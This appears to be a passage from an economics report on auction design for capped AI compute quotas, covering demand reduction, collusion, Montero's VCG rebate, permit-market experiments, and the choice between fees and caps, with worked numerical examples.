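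Neither format suits a developer that needs a minimum amount of compute for a training run and has little use for half of it. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan by two companies, Auctionomics and OneChronos, to sell chip time through combinatorial auctions, which let buyers bid for whole packages, such as an uninterrupted block of hours. A quota auction could also accept package bids, which would protect a developer from winning only half of what it needs. However, the developer could still profit by asking for a smaller package.

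### Auctions with rising prices

In an ascending clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price and each firm states how many quotas it wants. As long as total demand exceeds the cap, the auctioneer raises the price and the firms answer again. A firm may reduce its request between rounds but not increase it. All winners pay the final price.

The case for a clock auction that publishes demand after each round is that bidders can learn from one another. A developer unsure how much AI customers will pay next year could watch whether its rivals drop out and revise its own estimate. In a sealed auction, firms learn nothing about each other's bids until it is over. But publishing demand also reveals a good deal of private information to competitors. If a developer cuts its request from four quotas to three when the price reaches 5, its rivals learn roughly what a fourth quota is worth to it.

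Bidders in a clock auction can also use the rounds to coordinate. A firm that cuts its request early is in effect offering to share the quotas at a low price, and it can see whether the others accept. *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which three bidders competed for six units and learned whenever a rival reduced its request. Average revenue was 40 in the clock auction and 151 under pay-as-bid.

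The extra information from a clock auction may not be worth this risk. *Price Discovery in Emissions Permit Auctions* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2011) tested how well auction prices followed an unannounced change in the value of permits. Prices in both clock and sealed uniform-price auctions moved by roughly the predicted amount, though they were often too low. Prices in pay-as-bid auctions followed the change least closely. A sealed uniform-price auction can therefore provide much of the information that makes a clock auction attractive.

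### Buying after the auction

Resale does not necessarily repair the damage from a poor auction allocation, even though firms that received too few quotas can usually buy more from the winners afterwards. Montero shows that a large buyer may do better by staying out of the auction and buying only in the resale market.

In the running example, suppose the large buyer submits an empty schedule and the small buyers take all ten quotas. If they bid only for their own use, the auction price is zero, because the tenth quota is worth nothing to them. The large buyer then faces the same residual supply when buying from them as it would have in the auction. It buys the same 3.33 quotas at the same price of 3.33, but the regulator receives nothing.

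Small buyers who expected this would buy quotas to resell and would bid the auction price up to 3.33. The regulator would then collect 33.3, the same amount as when the large buyer reduces its demand inside the auction. Resale does not remove the large buyer's power in either case. Because quotas can be resold, a rule that restrains large firms only during the auction, such as a purchase limit, may move their buying to the following week.

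However, after buying 3.33 quotas, the large buyer still values another at 6.67, while the small firms would sell one for little more than 3.33. If it came back, it would buy another 1.11 at a price of 4.44, so small firms that expected it to return would refuse to sell at 3.33 in the first place. Staying out works best when the time for resale is short, or when the large buyer can convince the others that it will not come back.

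Resale also changes what firms bid in the auction. *Auctioning vs. grandfathering in cap-and-trade systems with market power and incomplete information* (Alvarez and André, 2013) models firms that anticipate whether they will buy or sell permits after the auction, so a permit's value to a firm depends partly on which it expects to do. In *Auctioning Emission Permits with Market Power* (Alvarez and André, 2016), one dominant firm has market power in both the auction and the resale market. Under particular assumptions about what the firms know, the auction always gives that firm fewer permits than it would hold if the emissions target were met at the lowest cost.

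### Experiments for a carbon auction

The most relevant experiments were done for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States. The ten founding states planned to auction close to 90% of their allowances and commissioned research on how to do it.

Burtraw and colleagues recruited 324 students, who earned about $30 each. Each participant ran a firm with five units of productive capacity. Half the firms needed one permit per unit, like gas plants, and half needed two, like coal plants. In the simplest sessions, 12 bidders competed for 60 permits, costs changed before every auction, and unused permits expired. Uniform-price, pay-as-bid and clock auctions all produced nearly competitive revenue, with no significant difference between them.

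The next sessions were more like a real permit market. There were only six bidders for 30 permits, each firm's costs stayed the same through 12 auctions, and participants could save permits or trade them after each sale. In half of these sessions, they could also discuss their bids in a chat room. The table gives average prices. The competitive price was $3.60, and the auctioneer accepted no bid below $2.

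| | Auction price, no chat | Resale price, no chat | Auction price, with chat | Resale price, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price | $3.21 | $3.20 | $2.66 | $2.86 |
| Pay-as-bid | $3.11 | $3.07 | $2.86 | $2.74 |
| Clock | $2.75 | $3.01 | $2.31 | $2.96 |

The clock auction raised the least revenue both with and without chat. Even without chat, bidders brought the price about halfway down from the competitive level to the minimum. With chat, 38% of clock auctions stopped at the minimum price. Burtraw and colleagues attribute this to how simple the agreement is, since bidders in a clock auction have to agree only on quantities, while in a sealed auction they must also agree on prices. One participant wrote, "bid for fewer permits earlier on so we can get permits cheaper."

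Revenue did not differ significantly between the two sealed formats, with or without chat. Chat significantly reduced revenue in the uniform-price auction but not under pay-as-bid, which is some reason to prefer pay-as-bid where firms are likely to collude. In all three formats, participants still achieved around 95% of the possible value after resale, so collusion mostly cost the seller money. But the more realistic sessions changed several conditions at once, so the experiment cannot show whether prices fell because there were fewer bidders, because costs were stable, or because participants could save and resell permits.

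Six bidders is close to the number in a market limited to the leading AI developers, and no participant could use more than a third of the permits. The chat room probably overstates the danger in one respect, since companies that openly agreed on bids would break competition law. But Burtraw and colleagues warn that power companies could disguise an appeal for lower bids as concern for the environment. AI developers could similarly disguise one by calling on one another to slow down for safety. A regulator would find it hard to object, since many advocates of a compute cap want developers to slow down.

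### Permit auctions in practice

The RGGI states chose quarterly sealed-bid auctions with a uniform price and a minimum price. Resources for the Future's *How Should Emissions Allowance Auctions Be Designed* describes the initial design as largely consistent with the researchers' recommendations. Buyers can resell allowances after each auction, and Potomac Economics' *Secondary Market Report* (2025) covers this trading.

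Jang, Seo and Oh report that the price in these auctions reached a record $26.73 per short ton in December 2025, almost nine times the price in late 2008. They link the increase to the depletion of reserves that had cushioned the market, and to changes in supply, demand and policy. A high price does not prove that bidders were honest, because researchers see only the bids, and honest bids might have produced a higher one.

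Sometimes the pattern of bids still suggests that a large bidder is reducing its demand to hold down the price. In 2004, Virginia sold nitrogen oxide allowances through a clock auction and did not tell bidders the total demand after each round. Burtraw and colleagues report that late in the sale, one bidder accounted for a large share of the remaining demand and could have ended the auction by requesting slightly less. It began reducing its request in small steps, apparently to find the point at which the price would stop rising. The researchers believe the bidder would have ended the auction sooner if Virginia had published total demand.

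## Making truthful bids the best bids

An auction could remove the motive for demand reduction by making each firm's payment depend only on the other firms' bids. *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2008) does this by adding a rebate to a uniform-price auction. In the original version, the bids also determine the number of permits, but the rebate works the same way when the cap is fixed.

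### The rebate, step by step

The regulator collects demand schedules and charges every winner the clearing price, as in any uniform-price auction. It then subtracts the other firms' schedules from the cap to get each firm's residual supply curve, which gives the price at which the others would give up one quota, then a second, and so on. The regulator refunds part of the charge so that the firm's final payment equals the area under this curve, up to the number of quotas it won.

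In the running example, the small buyers would give up the first quota for almost nothing and the fifth for 5. If the large buyer bids truthfully, it wins five quotas at a price of 5 and the regulator charges it 25. The area under its residual supply is ½ × 5 × 5 = 12.5, so it gets 12.5 back. Since five quotas are worth 37.5 to it, its surplus is 25.

Each small buyer has almost no effect on the price, so its residual supply is nearly flat at 5 and its rebate is close to zero.

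| | Truthful bids, no rebate | Demand reduction, no rebate | Truthful bids with the rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large buyer's gain | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 |
| Small buyers' gain | 12.5 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| Regulator's revenue | 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Total value | 75 | 72.2 | 75 |

The regulator collects more with the rebate than when the large buyer holds back its demand. The small buyers are worse off because they lose the low price they got when the large buyer held back.

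### Why truth is the best bid

With the rebate, the large buyer's bill for q quotas is q²/2, so each further quota costs it exactly what the small buyers would have paid for that quota. Its schedule affects how many quotas it gets but not these costs, so it does best to stop when one more quota would cost more than it is worth. With a truthful schedule, it gets exactly that number, which is five. If it asks for half of what it wants at each price, it gets 3.33 quotas and its surplus falls to 22.2. If it exaggerates enough to win six, its surplus is 24.

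The same reasoning holds when the other bids are false. Suppose the small buyers ask for only half of what they want. The large buyer can then get five quotas free, and the price of each further quota rises from zero at a rate of 2 per quota. A truthful schedule gets it 6.67 quotas, at which point the price of a further quota and its value to the buyer are both 3.33. No other schedule would leave it better off. Economists use the term "dominant strategy" for a bid that is best whatever the others do. The large buyer also has no reason to skip the auction, since buying 3.33 quotas afterwards in a single order would give it a surplus of only 16.7.

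Montero's rebate is an application of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which William Vickrey began in 1961 and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended in the early 1970s. Under this rule, each bidder pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = (the most value the others could get without the bidder) − (the value they get with it).

Without the large buyer, the small buyers would hold all ten quotas, worth 50 to them. With it, they hold five, worth 37.5. The difference is 12.5, which equals the area under the curve.

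The formula also gives a short general proof that truthful bids are best. A firm's gain, the value of its own quotas minus this payment, equals the total value of everyone's quotas minus an amount the firm cannot influence. The firm therefore wants the total value to be as high as possible. The regulator chooses the allocation that maximises the total according to the bids, so the firm does best by bidding its true values.

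Ausubel and Milgrom (2006), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, point out that this also saves firms the cost of studying competitors, since a firm's best bid does not depend on what its competitors bid. But the proof assumes that each firm knows what a quota is worth to it. If that value depends partly on its rivals' forecasts of demand for AI, no efficient auction can make bidding truthfully the firm's best choice whatever the others do. A truthful bid also includes anything the firm gains by keeping a quota from a competitor.

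Another problem is that limited budgets can prevent truthful bidding. A developer that bids truthfully for five quotas reports a value of 37.5 but pays only 12.5. If the rules forbid a developer from bidding more than it can afford, it may have to understate its demand even when it could easily pay the final bill.

### Five polluters on the Bío-Bío

In his 2009 survey, Montero calculates how the auction would work with truthful bids from three pulp and paper mills and two sewage plants on an 18-kilometre stretch of the Bío-Bío river in southern Chile. The mills and plants discharge waste that uses up oxygen in the water. The target is at least 8.35 milligrams of oxygen per litre at a point downstream, compared with 5.27 if they do nothing.

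Meeting the target with a uniform limit on waste concentration would cost $11.7 million a year. Under the auction, the firms would spend $3.76 million on cleaning up and $2.48 million on permits, a total of $6.2 million. A kilogram of waste does more harm from some plants than from others, so permit prices range from $56 to $7,225 per kilogram of daily discharge, but the price per unit of oxygen lost is the same for every plant. Multipliers could similarly adjust a compute quota for risk or location.

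The annual rebates range from $38 for the smallest sewage plant to $577,913 for the Inforsa mill, which gets back almost half of its initial bill. The Forestal Santa Fe mill has a larger initial bill but gets back less than a tenth of it. By Montero's demand figures, the price would fall by only about a fifth if Santa Fe left the auction, because Inforsa would want many of its permits. The price would fall much further if Inforsa left, because the other firms would have much less use for its permits. The rebate therefore depends on how much the other firms want a firm's permits as well as on how many it buys.

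The saving of about $5.5 million is weak evidence for the rebates themselves, because most of it comes from letting the firms that can clean up cheaply do more of the cleanup. A well-chosen free allocation would also achieve this. Montero does not calculate the outcome of an ordinary uniform-price auction in which the mills understated their demand. His auction also leaves Inforsa worse off than the uniform limit does, with annual costs of $4.14 million instead of $3.55 million.

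### Different prices for the same quota

In the running example, the large buyer pays an average of 2.5 per quota and the small buyers pay about 5. This difference would be hard to defend in public. One defence is that each buyer pays 5 for its last quota, which is why the quotas go to the right firms. The small buyers also pay no more than they would in a fully competitive auction, though they pay more than the 3.33 they would if the large buyer understated its demand.

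A better-designed payment rule could not avoid the difference. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, under weak assumptions, only the VCG payments make truthful bidding a dominant strategy, always produce the most valuable allocation, and involve no payments to or from losing bidders.

Khezr and MacKenzie, in *An efficient and implementable auction for environmental rights*, avoid the rebates by giving up part of that efficiency. In their basic design, each firm names one price for all the quotas it wants, and the regulator fills bids from the highest price down. If too few quotas remain to fill the next bid in full, that bidder gets nothing and the regulator withholds the remaining quotas. Suppose three developers each want four of ten quotas and value each quota at 9, 7 and 5 respectively. The first two developers get four quotas each at a price of 5 per quota, and the regulator withholds the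 other two, which were worth 10 in total to the third developer.

That may be tolerable when each bidder is small, but with a few large developers it could leave much of the cap unused. Khezr and MacKenzie also assume that everyone knows the maximum number of quotas each firm wants, which a compute regulator would struggle to find out. Their extension to falling marginal values requires these values to fall at the same rate for every firm.

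A minimum price is a simpler way to narrow the gap. If the regulator sells no quota for less than 3, the large buyer's bill rises from 12.5 to 17, or 3.4 per quota. Bidding truthfully is still best for the buyer because the minimum does not depend on its bid. But a minimum above 5 would leave quotas unsold, and the regulator does not know the clearing price in advance.

### Where the money goes

Khezr and MacKenzie object that Montero's rebates use up revenue that a government could spend on tax cuts or public goods. But without the rebates, large bidders understate their demand, which also reduces revenue. The table compares the two auctions for equal bidders with the same total demand as in the running example. The middle column assumes the same linear bidding as before.

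| Equal bidders | Revenue with demand reduction | Revenue with truthful bids and rebates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 43.8 | 47.2 |

With five developers, the rebates take an eighth of the 50 that the regulator initially charges, while demand reduction would cost it a third.

Companies are more likely to complain that the regulator keeps too much, since they would pay nothing if it gave the quotas away. But the regulator cannot simply hand back all the revenue, because a firm's bid affects what the others pay. Suppose the large buyer receives half of what the regulator collects. It then gains when the small buyers pay more, so it exaggerates its demand enough to get six quotas instead of five.

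To avoid this, Montero has the regulator set each firm's additional refund at the average of what the other firms would have paid in an auction without it. Five equal developers would get back 33.9 of the 43.8 they paid. On the Bío-Bío, the refunds reduce net payments from $2.48 million to $0.39 million.

In the running example, the formula gives the large buyer nothing, because without that buyer the small buyers could have all ten quotas for free. The small buyers share almost all of the 37.5, which would largely answer the complaint about unequal prices. But the formula takes little account of a firm's size, so it could attract sham bidders. For example, the smaller sewage plant on the Bío-Bío would pay $23,561 for its permits and receive a refund of about $614,000. A regulator would have to decide in advance which firms qualify.

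According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a related scheme can return all the money if firms bid based on what they expect from one another, but in general some firms would then prefer not to take part. This hardly matters for Plan A, because its revenue is meant to go to citizens.

The same payment rule is less suitable for later trading between firms. A regulator selling quotas funds the rebates from its revenue, but when firms own the quotas, someone else has to cover any difference between what buyers pay and what sellers must receive. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), which studies trade in cuts to electricity supply, therefore uses VCG payments as a benchmark rather than proposing them for actual use.

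### Showing the regulator one's demand

A truthful schedule reveals to the regulator what the firm would pay for each quota it might buy. Companies that keep such figures out of their public filings would worry about leaks and about how the regulator might use the information. If the regulator used this year's bids to set next year's minimum price or free allocation, firms would again have a reason to shade their bids, since the proof covers only a single auction. There could also be a public outcry if it emerged that a developer had paid 12.5 for quotas it valued at 37.5.

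Ausubel and Milgrom reply that encryption can let outsiders check the result without seeing the bids. They also describe Ausubel's rising-price auction, which reveals less. Whenever the other bidders' total demand falls below the number of quotas on offer, a firm has "clinched" the difference and buys it at the current price. In the running example, the small buyers want only nine quotas when the price reaches 1, so the large buyer has clinched one. By the time the price reaches 5, it has clinched five quotas at an average of 2.5, the same as under Montero's rule. No bidder reveals what it would have paid above 5. A developer on a tight budget can also watch its spending as the price rises.

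*The Tiered Clinching Auction with Applications to Carbon Offset Markets* (2026) adapts this idea to carbon offsets. It proves that bidding truthfully is each bidder's best strategy if the others do the same. If bidders learn nothing about one another's bids during the auction, bidding truthfully is best whatever the others do. This would give a compute regulator another reason to keep demand secret during the sale, as Virginia did in 2004.

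### Cartels

*Bidder collusion* (2006) describes collusion as probably the most serious practical threat to an auction's revenue. Montero's rule makes collusion profitable, because a group that bids as one firm has more influence on the price and gets a larger rebate. If two of five equal developers combine their bids, their joint bill falls from 17.5 to 13.3. If all five combine their bids, they get the ten quotas for free.

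Montero argues that the allocation stays efficient even when bidders collude. A cartel does best when one member submits the group's true joint demand and the others submit empty schedules. The members then divide the quotas among themselves according to who values them most. In the example with two colluding developers, the other three still win the same quotas at the same price, and only the regulator is worse off.

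This argument assumes that the cartel can divide its quotas efficiently, but developers that hide their demand from the regulator may also hide it from one another. Even if the cartel does divide them efficiently, it would still reduce revenue, which is a problem for a government that planned to spend it. The minimum price of 3 would at least guarantee the government 30 when everyone colludes.

### Training runs that need a block of quotas

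Quotas are complements for a developer that needs a minimum amount of compute for a training run, meaning that each quota is worth more to the developer when it has the others.

Complements also cause trouble for ordinary markets. Suppose a developer needs six quotas for a run worth 30 and has no use for fewer, while the small buyers have their usual demand. Below a price of 5, the developer wants six and the small buyers want more than five, which is too many in total. Above 5, the developer drops out and the small buyers want fewer than five, so no price clears the market. The most valuable allocation gives the developer six quotas and the small buyers four, for a total value of 62. The VCG rule can produce this allocation if the developer may bid for the whole block, and it charges the developer 18, the value the small buyers lose.

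However, the VCG rule can perform very badly in such cases. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two radio licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while each of two others would pay $2 billion for one licence. Those two bidders win and pay nothing, because for each winner, the other bidders would get $2 billion of value in total whether or not that winner took part.

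False bids can then be profitable too. If the two smaller bidders each value a licence at only $0.5 billion, they should lose. But if each claims a value of $2 billion, they win both licences and pay nothing. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names. For compute, the two bidders could be a developer and a cloud company that owns part of it.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that these problems cannot occur if every bidder's marginal value falls with each additional unit. A single bidder that needs a block of units can cause them, depending on the others' demand. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this risk reason enough to reject the VCG rule in most practical cases, and Khezr and MacKenzie write that no large-scale application has ever used it.

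How much this matters for compute depends on what the quota covers. Under a broad cap, a developer like Anthropic, which uses one pool of chips for training, research and customers, could use leftover quotas even if it had too few for its largest run. Its marginal value would probably fall fairly smoothly, making Montero's auction a serious option. Under a cap on high-stakes training alone, as Christoph proposes, a developer might have no other use for half a block, and the auction would be much riskier.

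## Setting the cap when only the buyers know their demand

An auction with truthful bids can allocate ten quotas to the firms that value them most, but the regulator still has to decide whether ten is the right number. A cap set too tight stops valuable work, and one set too loose allows harm that the scheme exists to prevent. The regulator can't weigh these risks against each other without knowing how much developers lose when they get less compute.

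### What compute is worth to a developer

That loss depends partly on how much research slows when a developer has fewer chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute (an exponent of 0.5), so halving the compute slows research by 29%. But the paper considers exponents from about 0.3 to 0.85 compatible with the evidence, which would put the slowdown between 19% and 45%.

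Demand also depends on planned training runs, which companies keep secret. Companies are themselves unsure how much compute they will need. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years before it knows how much its customers will use.

Efficiency gains are hard for the regulator to allow for, even when it foresees them. Suppose a new model needs 40% less compute per task, and its developer cuts the price by 40%. If the elasticity of customers' demand is 1.1, compute use rises by about 5% because they order so many more tasks, but if the elasticity is 0.8, compute use falls by about 10%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites short-run estimates of this elasticity just above 1, and adds that the response may be larger in the long run.

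Anthropic's share-sale filing gives a better clue to the value of research compute. Customers want more compute than Anthropic has, yet the company uses most of its compute for purposes other than serving them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* infers from this that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue it would earn from customers.

The accounts allow a rough estimate of that revenue. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 and received $16.29 billion from them. After partner fees and marketing, each dollar of compute for customers brought in about $5.50. If the customers it could not serve would have paid the same prices, another dollar of research compute must have been worth at least $5.50 to Anthropic.

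This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic has restricted who can use some models for safety reasons, so it may have held back some of those sales for safety rather than research. The figure also changes quickly. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of total compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Research compute is valuable partly because it helps developers stay ahead of rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. A cap that slowed every developer could weaken this motive, so developers' compute spending before the scheme may overstate their demand under it.

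Market prices offer limited help. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes compute being traded through long contracts and opaque networks of middlemen. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. Such reports would help a regulator enforce a cap, but they would not show how much another unit of compute would be worth to a company.

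### Why the regulator can't just ask

The right cap also depends on harm. Suppose that in the running example the last unit of compute does harm of Q/2 when firms use Q units in total. When the two sides share the compute equally, its marginal value is 10 − Q/2. Marginal harm and marginal value are both 5 at ten units, so ten is the best cap. At that cap, the compute is worth 75 and does total harm of 25, for a net value of 50.

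If the regulator gives each side half of the quotas free and bases the cap on reported demand, the large buyer will exaggerate its demand. By reporting a marginal value of 14 − q instead of 10 − q, it raises the cap to 12. Each side then has six quotas instead of five and gains 4.5, while the harm to everyone else rises by 11.

If the regulator charged a fee for each unit of compute instead of issuing quotas, the large buyer would understate its demand rather than overstate it. An honest report would lead to a fee of 5. If the large buyer reports 6 − q, the regulator expects less computing, and therefore less harm from the last unit, so it sets the fee at 4. Each side then uses six units, and the total is again 12.

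### A fee or a cap

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman recognised that firms have reason to distort what they tell a planner, whether the planner sets prices or quantities. He asked which works better once the planner has learned what it can and must act on an imperfect estimate.

With a fee, the harm from the last unit may turn out higher or lower than the fee because the regulator cannot be sure how much compute firms will use. With a cap, it knows the quantity but not what the last unit is worth. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a fee over a cap, rewritten for compute, is

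Δ = σ²(v − h)/(2v²).

Here v is how much the combined marginal value of compute falls with each extra unit, h is how much the marginal harm rises, and σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the marginal value. The fee is better when Δ is positive.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose marginal value is u higher than expected. Under a fee, firms then use u/v more units. These units are worth u²/(2v) more than the fee and do hu²/(2v²) more harm than the fee covers. Δ is the difference between these two amounts, averaged over possible errors.

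In the running example, v is 0.5. The table shows the loss relative to the ideal quantity when each side's marginal value turns out to be 12 − q or 8 − q instead of 10 − q. The tenth unit causes harm of 5 in every row.

| Rise in marginal harm per extra unit (h) | Loss under a cap of 10 | Loss under a fee of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 12.8 |

A fee works well when harm rises slowly with compute, because the fee then stays close to the marginal harm. When harm rises steeply, even a small excess of compute does a lot of damage, and a cap is safer. The choice therefore depends on the purpose of the scheme. One year's carbon emissions hardly change the total in the atmosphere, so their marginal harm is nearly constant. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that for greenhouse gases, price controls produce several times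 the expected net benefit of quantity controls. A scheme meant to cut emissions from data centres should probably use a fee. If the danger comes from a training run that passes some critical size, harm could rise very steeply near that size, and a cap would be better.

Uncertainty about the level of harm does not affect Δ unless it is related to demand. For AI the two may well be related, because a discovery that makes research compute more valuable could also make it more dangerous. Weitzman shows that such a link favours quantities. If marginal harm rises by 1 whenever marginal value rises by 2, and falls by 1 whenever marginal value falls by 2, the tie in the middle row becomes an advantage of 4 for the cap.

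Uncertainty about v also strengthens the case for a cap, because a fee can lead to a very large error if demand responds more strongly than expected. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, studies a planner who cannot assign probabilities to the possible costs and guards against the worst case. Hill shows that when the slope of marginal cost is severely uncertain, the best permit scheme is strictly more efficient than the best tax. Regulators seem to be in the planner's position, because they know so little about the returns to research compute.

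In Weitzman's model, firms take the fee as given, which is reasonable even for a large developer because the regulator sets the fee. But under a cap, a large buyer can influence the price of quotas. In the example, if the regulator sells ten quotas in an ordinary uniform-price auction, the large buyer's demand reduction causes a further loss of 2.78 whichever way demand turns out. A cap is then better than a fee only if the slope of harm exceeds about 0.85, rather than 0.5. Large buyers therefore weaken the case for a cap unless the regulator can restrain them.

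### Adding a fee and a subsidy to the cap

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines the two controls. In this scheme, firms trade a fixed number of permits, but a firm can exceed its permits by paying a fee for each extra unit. The regulator also pays a subsidy, lower than the fee, for each unused permit. No firm would pay more than the fee for a permit or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the permit price stays between those limits.

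In the running example, take a cap of 10, a fee of 6 and a subsidy of 4. If each side's marginal value is 12 − q, the clearing price would be 7 without the fee. With the fee, each side expands until another unit is worth 6, and total use rises to 12. If marginal value is 8 − q, the subsidy makes each side stop at four units, for a total of 8. Both totals are optimal when marginal harm is Q/2, whereas a simple cap or fee would lose 2 in either case. The scheme fits other errors in estimating demand less well. When marginal value is 11 − q, the best total is 11, but the firms still use 10.

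Roberts and Spence assume that firms take the permit price as given, but their subsidy still stops a large buyer from pushing it below 4. The subsidy could be expensive if the government gave the quotas away and then had to buy some back.

In *To Tell the Truth* (1977), Evan Kwerel used a similar promise to buy back permits so that firms would report honestly. Applied to compute, his scheme starts with firms reporting their demand, which the regulator uses to calculate the best cap. The regulator then promises to buy back any unused quota at a price equal to the harm of the last unit under that cap. Finally, firms buy the quotas and trade them.

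In the running example, honest reports lead to a cap of 10 and a buy-back price of 5, and quotas trade at 5. If firms exaggerate their demand until the cap reaches 12, the buy-back price rises to 6, and nobody will sell a quota for less. If they understate their demand until the cap falls to 8, scarcity raises the price to 6. Honest reporting therefore gives the lowest price, which firms want if they have to buy their quotas. A firm with more free quotas than it needs would prefer a high price, so the scheme works poorly with generous free allocation.

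Honesty is also a firm's best choice only if the other firms are honest. If they exaggerate, it would do better to understate its own demand and bring the cap back to 10.

Kwerel assumes that firms are price-takers once trading begins, and a large buyer can exploit that. In the running example, the buyer does best to report a marginal value of 8.67 − q, which reduces the cap to 9.33 and the buy-back price to 4.67. The buyer then buys four quotas at that price and gains 13.3, compared with 12.5 from reporting honestly. A price-taker whose true demand matched the report would also have bought four, so the buyer's purchases would not reveal the misreport. The misreport reduces net value after harm only slightly, from 50 to 49.3.

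Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, observe that regulators rarely use the innovative schemes economists have designed for such problems.

### Letting the bids set the cap

Montero notes that his truthful auction can set the number of permits as well as decide who gets them. The regulator publishes a schedule of the harm from each additional unit, collects the firms' demand schedules, and issues quotas until the next one would be worth less to firms than the harm it would cause. With marginal harm of Q/2, truthful bids in the running example lead to a cap of 10 and a price of 5. If both sides' marginal values were 12 − q, the cap would rise to 12 and the price to 6 without the regulator having to forecast demand.

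The large buyer's residual supply now includes the quotas that the regulator would issue at a higher price. The buyer's first quota costs 3.33 and its fifth costs 5. The regulator charges it 25 and returns 4.2, so it pays 20.8, which equals the 6.9 in value that the small buyers lose because of its presence plus the 13.9 in additional harm. As with a fixed cap, the large buyer's best strategy is to bid truthfully, so the scheme does not need firms to be price-takers.

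Much of the benefit remains if the regulator keeps the supply schedule but drops the rebate and runs an ordinary uniform-price auction. The large buyer would then take four quotas at a price of 4.67, the same outcome as when it misreports its demand in Kwerel's scheme. The loss after counting harm is 0.67, compared with 2.78 under a fixed cap, because the regulator issues fewer quotas when the buyer holds back, so the price falls less than it would under a fixed cap.

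Both versions need a schedule of harm per unit of compute, and nobody has measured one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* bases its risk functions on the judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and presents its results as implications of those judgments, not as estimates. It runs its scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, then again with 25%. Tripling marginal harm in the running example would lower the best cap from ten units to five.

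A single harm schedule may also be the wrong tool. In the paper's model, risk depends on how a developer divides its compute, and more safety research can reduce that risk, so an extra unit of compute could raise or lower the total depending on its use. A multiplier for risky work, like the one Christoph proposes, would partly solve this problem, but the regulator would then need a harm schedule for each kind of work.

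### Minimum prices

A government that cannot estimate harm will probably choose the cap by negotiation. It can still limit a large buyer's power by setting a minimum price for quotas (a reserve price). The table again uses a fixed cap of ten quotas, sold in a uniform-price auction without rebates.

| Minimum price | Large buyer takes | Small buyers take | Unsold | Revenue | Value of compute lost |
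|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0 | 33.3 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 48 | 11 |

At a minimum price of 4, the small buyers want six quotas. The large buyer can have the other four without raising the price, and it gains nothing by taking fewer because the price cannot fall. At a minimum of 5, it takes its full efficient share. At 6, each side wants only four quotas, and two remain unsold.

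A minimum that is too high by 1 therefore loses 11 in compute value, while one that is too low by 1 loses 1. The gap is smaller if using the unsold quotas would have caused harm. With marginal harm of Q/2, leaving two quotas unsold prevents harm of 9, so the net loss falls to 2. A regulator that is confident its cap is not too loose should still err towards a low minimum.

The right minimum price depends on demand, which the regulator does not know. If both sides' marginal values were 8 − q, a minimum of 5 would leave four quotas unsold. If they were 12 − q, the large buyer would hold the price down to 5.33. That is above the minimum, so the minimum would have no effect and the loss would again be 2.78.

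Demand for compute can change by more than this in a few months. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that the hourly rental price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had doubled since February 2026, and that the older H100 had become 63% more expensive in a month. A minimum price fixed for several years would soon either have no effect or be far too high.

Using last year's quota price as the minimum would not solve the problem. If the large buyer held the price down to 3.33 last year, a minimum of 3.33 would let it do so again. A minimum that rises with the number of quotas sold, which amounts to the supply schedule described above, would work better.

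### Price ceilings and reserves

A price ceiling protects small buyers from a large seller. If the large firm receives all ten quotas free, it sells 3.33 at a price of 6.67 without a ceiling. If the regulator promises to sell extra quotas at 6, the large firm cannot charge more than that. It sells four at 6, and the loss falls from 2.78 to 1. The regulator does not sell any extra quotas, so the total stays at ten.

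If the regulator promised to sell unlimited quotas, a rise in demand could push compute use above the cap, as can happen with the fee in Roberts and Spence's scheme. The regulator could instead hold a limited reserve. In this example, one quota would be enough to make the seller accept 6. If the seller let the regulator sell that quota and then exploited the remaining demand, it would end up with 63.5 in compute and cash instead of 66.

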